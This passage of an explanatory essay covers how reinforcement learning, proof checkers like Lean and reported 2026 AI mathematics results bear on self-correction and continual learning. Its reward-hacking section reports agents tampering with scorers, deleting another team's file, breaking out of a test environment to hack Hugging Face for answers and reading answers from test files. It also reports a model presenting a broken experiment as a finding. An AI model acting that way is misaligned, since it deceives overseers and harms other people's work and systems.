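*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a habit can spread within a few rounds. The main task is to say whether a string of 50 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The training text contains long answers, which keep a running tally, and short answers, which give only the result. A model easily learns to keep the tally, so its long answers are right. But it can't learn to give the result in one step from any reasonable amount of data, so its short answers are right only about half the time.

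Suppose 1% of attempts are long. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are long and right, and 4,950 of the 9,900 short ones are right by luck. The developers keep only the right answers and train on those, and 100 out of 5,050 is almost 2%. In general, a share $p$ of long answers becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = 2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of a long answer double every round.

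| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long attempts | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 24% | 39% | 56% |
| Right attempts | 50.5% | 51% | 52% | 54% | 57% | 62% | 70% | 78% |

Developers often test a model by taking the most probable token at every step instead of sampling, which makes the change look abrupt. The model starts a long answer with probability $p$, and makes a short guess that happens to match the first token of the tally with probability $(1-p)/2$. After that token, continuing is more probable than stopping once $p$ passes one third, which happens here in round six. The test score then jumps from about 50% to 100%, although the model could do the tally all along.

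In the experiments, a small transformer trained on text in which 25% of the answers were long still scored at chance on this test after nearly 13 million examples. Brief reinforcement learning raised its score to 100%. It also took models multiplying five-digit numbers from almost 0% to almost 100%. But on seven-digit numbers, when only 10% of the examples were long, the model never learned the long method from text, so reinforcement learning had no long method to reinforce.

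The same algebra applies to checking if "long" answers are replaced by answers in which the model checks its work. If checking never fails and unchecked answers are right with probability $q$, the odds of a checked answer grow by a factor of $1/q$ per round. At $q$ = 50%, they double each round. At $q$ = 90%, checking that starts in 1% of attempts takes 44 rounds to reach half of them. Training of this kind should therefore teach checking fastest on problems that the model usually gets wrong without it. If no attempt ever includes checking, the training can't make it more common.

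### New abilities or more frequent ones

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A problem that the model solves 2% of the time adds little to pass@1, but the model will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. This table gives their results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, trained with GRPO on problems from Omni-MATH and tested on others.

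| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The model became nearly three times as likely to solve a new Omni-MATH problem at the first attempt, but the range of problems it could ever solve shrank. Another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while its base model solved those 19 and four more. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' scores, since Yue and colleagues found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that one base model solved. Training on a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised the scores for every number of attempts $k$.

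They argue that the model's starting point limits what reinforcement learning can find. A model can produce so many possible texts that blind search would almost never find a reward, so training has to search near what the model already learned from human text.

GRPO's formula adds to the problem. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the hardest questions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked around this by giving the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its range before each of three rounds of training. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while plain training lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions came from a teacher, though, this result partly supports Yue and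 colleagues.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the falling pass@256, which is that the model trains too much on problems it can already solve. One success in eight attempts already implies a pass@256 of almost 100%, so more practice on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can crowd out rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their training data, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, without a teacher. This is the best evidence here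 that the shrinking range comes from how developers run the training and isn't inherent in it.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, based on the fact that success rates multiply along a chain of steps, as in LeCun's argument about errors. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Practice on easier problems can produce that improvement without teaching the model any new kind of step, and the model can then solve a problem it could not have solved in any realistic number of attempts. Whether to call that a new ability seems to me a matter of definition.

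The results from late 2026 mostly favour amplification. Yang compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, and measured how much of each gain came from problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four physics and mathematics sets. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain on physics came from the trained model being right more often on problems already within the starting model's range. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, from July, proposes distinguishing between preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones, and argues that ordinary RLVR does the second.

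Longer training may do more. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a short run mainly taught a model to format its answers, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Differences in scale are another reason for caution. The largest models that Yue and colleagues and Yang compared have 32 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts, more than ten times as many as the 450-step run in the table.

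Amplification helps self-correction more than one would infer from the pass@k figures. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, somebody has to pick out the right one, and a model that solves it at the first attempt removes that need. The limit of amplification matters for kinds of mistake that the base model never catches, since no successful attempt would contain the correction. This is close to LeCun's worry about unfamiliar mistakes.

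### What changes inside the model

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for the gains from reinforcement learning. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model generated the text, except where the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and there the trained model supplied the token. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone, and so recovered 90.5% of the gain.

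Some of these choices were trivial. Making the base model begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35% of the gain. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Self-correction depends on stopping to reconsider at the right points, and Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that training improves this timing.

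Reinforcement learning may not improve a model's underlying ability to detect errors. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the solutions of a 1-billion-weight model and trained simple classifiers to spot them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training they examined, while pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that it fell in larger models. But the study covered one small model with a small gain, and the first stage came 200 steps into training, so it would have missed any earlier change. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracked internal features in a model and found that about 86% of their growth came within the first 50 steps.

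### Is this still next-token training?

*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis, 2024) argued that reinforcement learning was making "next-word predictor" a less and less useful description of language models. At the time, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to make small adjustments to models based on human preferences. It now accounts for much more of what models can do, so the description is worth reconsidering.

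The policy-gradient formula contains the same log-probabilities as the next-token loss, so Tsilivis and colleagues describe the method as next-token prediction on the model's own guesses, weighted by reward. But next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the text, including its errors, whereas average reward is highest when all the probability goes to right answers, however rarely people write them. A model trained this way still generates autoregressively, but predicting text is no longer its only training goal.

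How far the model has moved from its base model depends on the measure. The Olmo team spent most of its training time on the base model, and Zhang and colleagues could let their base model choose 96% of tokens. But choosing the other 4% differently nearly doubled that base model's score. "Autoregressively trained" describes how such a model started better than it describes the last stage of its training.

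R1-Zero is evidence against the view that writing one token at a time rules out self-correction, because it generates text that way and improved with only a reward for right answers. Critics of learning by imitation can cite the same result as support, because the improvement came when imitation stopped being the only goal. They still have to account for the base model, since every system described here began by predicting text. Whether reinforcement learning could work without that start is a separate question. Neither reading answers Byrnes's objection, because developers freeze the weights again when training ends.

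## What models achieve when their work can be checked

The automatic checks that supply rewards during training can also guide a finished model. The model writes an attempt, a program tests it, and the result enters the context window as text. If the attempt failed, the model tries again with the failure message in its context. Miranda argues that the useful comparison is therefore between the same autoregressive model with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive models and other designs.

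How much checking helps depends on the checker. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and reports where the proof fails. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones, so it misses any fault that those inputs don't trigger. For an essay or a research plan, the only automatic checker may be a second model, which was trained on much of the same text as the first and can make the same mistakes.

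### What a good checker adds

Suppose that a model gets each step wrong with probability $e$, and that the checker accepts every correct step but misses a share $m$ of the errors. The model retries each step until the checker accepts it. The chance that an accepted step is wrong is then

$$q = \frac{em}{1-e+em}$$

With a 1% error rate and a checker that misses 1% of errors, $q$ is about one in 10,000. The probability of finishing a 1,000-step task without an undetected error is then $(1-q)^{1000}$, or about 90%, compared with 0.004% for the model alone. Checking adds about ten attempts over the whole task, whereas voting three times on every step tripled the work and reached 74%. Even if the checker wrongly rejected half of all correct steps, the model would succeed about 82% of the time, with about twice as many attempts.

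The 90% figure assumes the checker is equally likely to catch every error, but a reviewing model that shares the first model's misunderstandings will miss some errors every time. The table assumes the checker can never catch a certain share of errors and misses 1% of the rest.

| Errors the checker can never catch | 1,000-step tasks without an undetected error |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
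| 10% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| All | 0.004% |

Retrying is also risky on hard steps. If a model gets a step wrong 99% of the time, the formula gives a $q$ of 50% with the original checker, and at 99.9% it gives 91%. The model makes so many wrong attempts that the checker may well accept one before a right one appears. A system that searches for rare solutions therefore needs a checker that misses almost no errors.

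### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics has checkers of that quality, and errors matter much less when a program can catch them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), many mathematicians dismissed language models as too error-prone to be useful until the Olympiad results of mid-2025.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long. A referee reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish, and if they missed an error in one line per million, about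 17 errors would remain.

Checking the proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on the grounds that the formal statement of the hypothesis is right, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof.

The first ground needs human judgement, because Lean could accept a valid proof of a different theorem if someone defined the zeta function wrongly. But the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement. A treemap of the code by pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that two files contain the whole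 claim and the other 175,185 only support it, so a reader has little to examine.

Checkers can also have faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being told to, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. Other programmers have written more checkers in different languages, which in practice guards against shared blind spots because the checkers are unlikely to all contain the same bug.

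In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran many of these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped both to write the proof and to check it. This matters little because the verdicts came from ordinary programs, and dozens of other people compiled the code themselves. One independent checker verified the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the result having been assumed as an extra axiom.

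Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A finished Lean library contains only code that compiles, so it leaves out the failed attempts. We can't tell from it how many mistakes Lean caught during the search and how many Claude noticed first.

Passing a checker also doesn't show that a proof is readable. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms a second version, posted five days later, that is only 76,000 lines long.

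### Ten thousand agents, then one

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, roughly a century of work for a single agent. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

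It is less clear what people contributed, since a proof checker can settle whether the theorem is true but not where the idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

A month later OpenAI released 372 more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all of them came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, so huge teams of agents weren't necessary. Of the results, 63% solve their problem completely and another 27% solve special cases.

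OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on fewer than one in ten. At that rate, somebody or something has to separate the real proofs from the failures. Complete Lean certificates do this for 42% of the results, though four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. As with the Riemann proof, it is hard to tell the model's own corrections from those a checker prompted.

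djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

Checking a result can be far quicker than discovering it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July mathematicians verified overnight an AI result that resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. But checking can only start once someone has stated the problem precisely. Left to Solve, a public website where anyone can set an agent to work on open problems and a proof checker tests the proofs, lists 57,410 problems and has Lean statements for 1,939 of them.

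### How new are the ideas?

Early AI successes on open problems relied heavily on literature search. Scientific American described most of AI's help on about 100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as "souped-up literature search", though in at least two cases a model had built an original proof with little human input. Before the recent results, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, told Live Science that no AI system had produced anything interesting that mathematicians didn't already know. By July, he was calling the Jacobian result "a big day".

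Hunting for counterexamples, which can take more persistence than insight, doesn't appear to explain most of the models' success. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that they made up 21% of OpenAI's 372.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that seems to contain something new. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as finding exact solutions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that this one uses "a completely new bizarre code" built through a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier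 work without explaining why that work applied, and its claims made sense only after another model had gathered them from all over the text. Aaronson wrote that, at the time, people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs, even those that Lean had certified.

Other proofs use known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over time) in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and adds that mathematicians are often said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. Models should get credit for originality when they reuse a trick in a surprising place, if people do.

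A useful idea should also help with other problems. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane that had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder, human researchers adapted the main technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture.

Mathematics also depends on good definitions, however, and Lean would accept a pointless definition as readily as a fruitful one. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a preprint whose "real innovation" was the language that made its theorem possible, rather than the theorem itself. Two definitions were especially important, and both later appeared in a 700-page book. Models may also be good at inventing concepts, but a verified proof is not evidence that they are, and mathematicians have had only a few months to find out which of the new constructions are worth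 keeping.

### Work that no program can grade

Much professional work has no equivalent of Lean. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been unusable.

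Feedback alone may not be enough. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It had clear evidence that something was wrong, but it reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. Unlike a failed Lean proof, which can only mean that the proof is faulty, a failed experiment may mean that either the hypothesis or the set-up is wrong, and the researcher has to work out which.

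Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that scores rose in a newer round of tests, but none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for any loop in which a model reviews itself, because the model would approve its work too early instead of retrying.

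Two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor. Epoch had dropped an easy chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If the October and November scores are comparable, the best Claude score rose 17 points in a single release.

### Guessing

Facts are easy to check when a model can look them up, but it often has to rely on memory. Some leading models still produce plenty of hallucinations on tests designed to find them. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of the projects Mollick tried.

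The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026), it reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. This rate excludes the questions the model answered correctly, so a model that knew 70% of the answers and guessed at the same rate on the rest would be wrong on about 18% of all questions.

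In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (2026), the same firm put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. All three are language models that write token by token, so writing this way can't be what makes a model guess more than half the time. Training is the more likely cause. If a developer's tests reward a right answer and treat a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score.

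### How long a task can be

Errors have more time to do damage in longer tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays. Responsibilities changed during the day, and the agents had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but thirteen models completed fewer than 20%.

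The length of task that an agent can handle depends on how reliable it has to be. If Fable 5.2 failed at a constant rate, the earlier formula for task length would give it a 50% chance of finishing 17 hours of such work, a 90% chance of finishing 2.6 hours, and a 99% chance of finishing only 15 minutes. A constant rate is a crude assumption, for the reasons that apply to LeCun's formula, but the large gap between these figures is still informative. An employer who can inspect the result and ask for another attempt might accept a 50% chance of success, while one who can't would care much more about the 15-minute figure.

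Hours worked are therefore a poor measure on their own. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on Navier–Stokes and produced a correct proof, with a checker they could use to verify it. The simulated office required much less insight, but the agents had less feedback for correcting their mistakes.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A model can also pass a check without doing the work if there is an easier way. For example, a program that should sort any list could pass three known tests by storing the three expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking, and reinforcement learning can make it more common because training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward.

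Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, at least in scenarios like these.

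Some cheating goes well beyond a shortcut in the code. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Cheating also makes test scores misleading. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, which a model passes by finding a secret string. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but in 37.1% of those passes they had cheated, for example by looking up published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. They passed without cheating 26.1% of the time. Forbidding these methods and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models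 cheated more in response, and some cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

Rejecting one agent's cheat doesn't necessarily stop others from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated, and when the record only labelled it as rejected, most agents copied it. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new task with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

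This is a problem for the basic loop, which keeps failed attempts in the context window so that the model can learn from them. Sinha and colleagues found that a history of wrong sums led models to make more mistakes, and seeing a rejected cheat seems to have given Vaid's agents the idea of cheating. One possible remedy is to tell the model why an attempt was rejected without showing it the attempt, much as MAKER discarded its transcript after every move.

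### Whose correction is it?

Like models that use Lean or a test suite, people rely on outside help to find their mistakes. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes mathematicians who think a proof is complete, find a tiny error, rebuild the argument and uncover more errors. Colleagues and referees catch some of the mistakes that the author misses, and mathematicians now use Lean for this too. A critic could say that a model isn't correcting itself when a tool finds the mistake, but it would be odd to hold this help against models while counting it as part of human intelligence.

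A model that uses Lean corrects itself in the sense that matters for getting proofs right. It still has to understand the error message and think of a better step, and the Riemann proof shows how much a model can achieve this way.

People also correct the checks themselves. They vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and when AI models exposed bugs in Lean's kernel, people repaired the kernel and wrote new checkers. A good scientist who gets a strange reading considers whether the instrument is broken. GPT-6 Astra got a strange reading in its pilot experiment and mistook it for a discovery, and agents that cheat exploit a faulty test instead of reporting it. Models can help correct checks, and have found bugs in proof checkers, but the evidence so far is that they don't do so reliably unless someone asks.

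## Learning lasting lessons after training

Suppose an assistant reads 03/04 in a company's records as 4 March, and the user explains that the company writes the day first. The assistant gets later dates right while the explanation is in its context window. The next day it starts with an empty window and the same weights, so it is likely to repeat the mistake, like the coding assistant described earlier. A stricter checker might have caught the first error, but it wouldn't have helped the assistant retain the correction.

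Developers could let every conversation update a model's weights. They don't, according to the news site Transformer, because malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its original training. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large ones.

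### Why a new lesson can damage an old one

A model with two weights can show the problem. It multiplies each of its two inputs by that input's weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 for the inputs (1, 1). We then want to teach it to answer 3 for (1, 0). Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so only the first weight changes.

| Training | Weights | Answer to (1, 1), should be 2 | Answer to (1, 0), should be 3 |
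|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new lesson | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| On the new example only | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| On both examples | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |

The model can hold both answers, but training on the new example alone doesn't find weights that produce both, because the old example no longer contributes to the loss. Developers therefore mix old material with the new. They don't have to repeat all of pretraining, but they need a sample of everything they want the model to keep, and a large model has more skills than anyone can list.

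Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers and the adapter has rank 8, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as $W$. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, but the adapter can still do harm while it is in use. In the two-weight example, adding (2, 0) to the frozen weights produces the same wrong answer of 4. Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but would be a poor way to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

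### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Byrnes thinks adding facts without losing old ones is only a small part of continual learning. In his 2026 LessWrong post, he distinguishes information from knowledge. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years learning new ways of thinking about the field.

Byrnes makes the post's main argument, about learning by imitation, with the example of a deep Q-network, a program that starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. It estimates the future score for each possible move, then adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to what happens. A transformer trains on the record of these games, from the first clumsy ones to the last good ones, until it can predict the next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let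 it play on. Byrnes expects the transformer to copy the kinds of play it has seen, but not to keep improving for millions more moves as the Q-network would.

With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could search through all possible programs, find the Q-network's learning rule and run it. But training a transformer searches only among computations that a transformer can perform with fixed weights. Byrnes thinks that, in practice, none of these will reproduce millions of updates to another network's weights, each building on the last. The only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm itself, not just imitating.

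The theorems about written reasoning show that a transformer that writes enough tokens can carry out any computation, so the task isn't strictly impossible. Byrnes accepts this but considers it unrealistic. He is clearly right about the most literal method, in which the transformer writes out every weight of the Q-network after every step. With a million weights at one token each, a million steps would take a trillion tokens, or more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second. A model that could summarize what the Q-network had learned would need far fewer tokens, and most replies to Byrnes depend on such summaries.

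Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually write a continual learning algorithm that updates weights. In his post, he leaves open whether a language model could be part of it and whether language models could become superintelligent. In the comments, though, he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights.

### The linear algebra test

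Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text with linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail, even if it could write out an unlimited amount of reasoning.

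His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. A reader needs to understand matrices to understand matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication to understand eigenvectors. A typical sentence in the textbook connects one unfamiliar idea to another, and the model has to make sense of it in a single forward pass, with a limited number of layers, before it can write a useful token. At the next token it starts again with the same weights, so the textbook is as unfamiliar as before. According to Byrnes, the model's own notes don't help because they are just more text that it has to make sense of in the same way.

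A person would also find the first chapter baffling, but after a few weeks the same sentences would make sense, because her brain would have changed. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they wouldn't save much time, because her earlier self would still have to learn the concepts.

Byrnes offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts. Models also seem to struggle most with unusual private codebases, where many unfamiliar parts depend on one another. The mathematical results of late 2026 weaken this evidence somewhat. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that a model can invent a construction and use it, although one construction in a proof is much smaller than a field like linear algebra.

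### Notes and activations in place of new weights

Several commenters disagreed with Byrnes about how much a model can carry forward from one token to the next. When a transformer processes token 72 at layer 4, it can use what layer 3 computed for token 12, but not what layer 7 computed for that token. One commenter pointed out that written reasoning gets around this limit, because each new token goes back in at the first layer. A model might write out an explanation of matrices in terms that suit its own way of processing text, which would leave more layers for working on eigenvectors.

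This reply is an objection to the premise that every pass starts from scratch. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no possible text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. A short text certainly carries little information. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 16 bits, so a 1,000-token explanation carries no more than two kilobytes, though that may still be plenty for a good definition. An experiment could test Byrnes's claim by giving a fresh copy of the model only the notes that an earlier copy wrote. If the fresh copy did much better than one with only the textbooks, and kept improving as the notes grew, Byrnes would be wrong about notes.

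The same commenter argued that stored activations can do the job of new weights. As a transformer reads, it stores two vectors for every token in each layer, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For a later token it computes a query $q$ and uses the keys to decide how to mix the values. In a simplified form of attention, without the usual normalization, the result is

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = W_{\text{context}}\; q$$

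The context therefore acts as a weight matrix, and every new token changes it. MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery* describes a related proof by Akyürek and colleagues that a transformer can write a small linear model within its hidden states. So a frozen network can learn something in use. But another commenter noted that a transformer with $D$ layers can perform only about $D$ steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its context. That is dozens of steps, compared with the Q-network's million. Byrnes himself cites work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that models can imitate a few such steps.

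Neural networks seem able to imitate small learning rules. One commenter trained a recurrent network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training examples lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that a network can imitate a learner, but the method only keeps a count and an average for each machine, so the example doesn't show whether imitation would work for a learner with millions of weights.

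Another commenter cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to outdo the program it had learned from. Byrnes objected that the imitator had probably seen that program's later, better games, and the commenter agreed that he had misread the graph. Byrnes compared this to watching a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game's boss, then beating it yourself in five minutes with the same strategy. As a cleaner test, he suggested ending the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play and checking whether the imitator keeps improving past anything it saw.

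Another reply accepts that models might fail at linear algebra but denies that this matters much. The commenter argued that AI research already has well-developed concepts and can still make plenty of progress with few new ones. Byrnes partly supports this point when he says that somebody who had read two billion lines of code, which would take a century of nonstop reading, could do an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new. The mathematical results also support it, since models have solved many famous problems without first having to absorb a new field. To test the reply, researchers could follow a frozen model through a long research programme and see whether progress stalls when later results depend on concepts the model introduced earlier.

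### What holdout experiments have found

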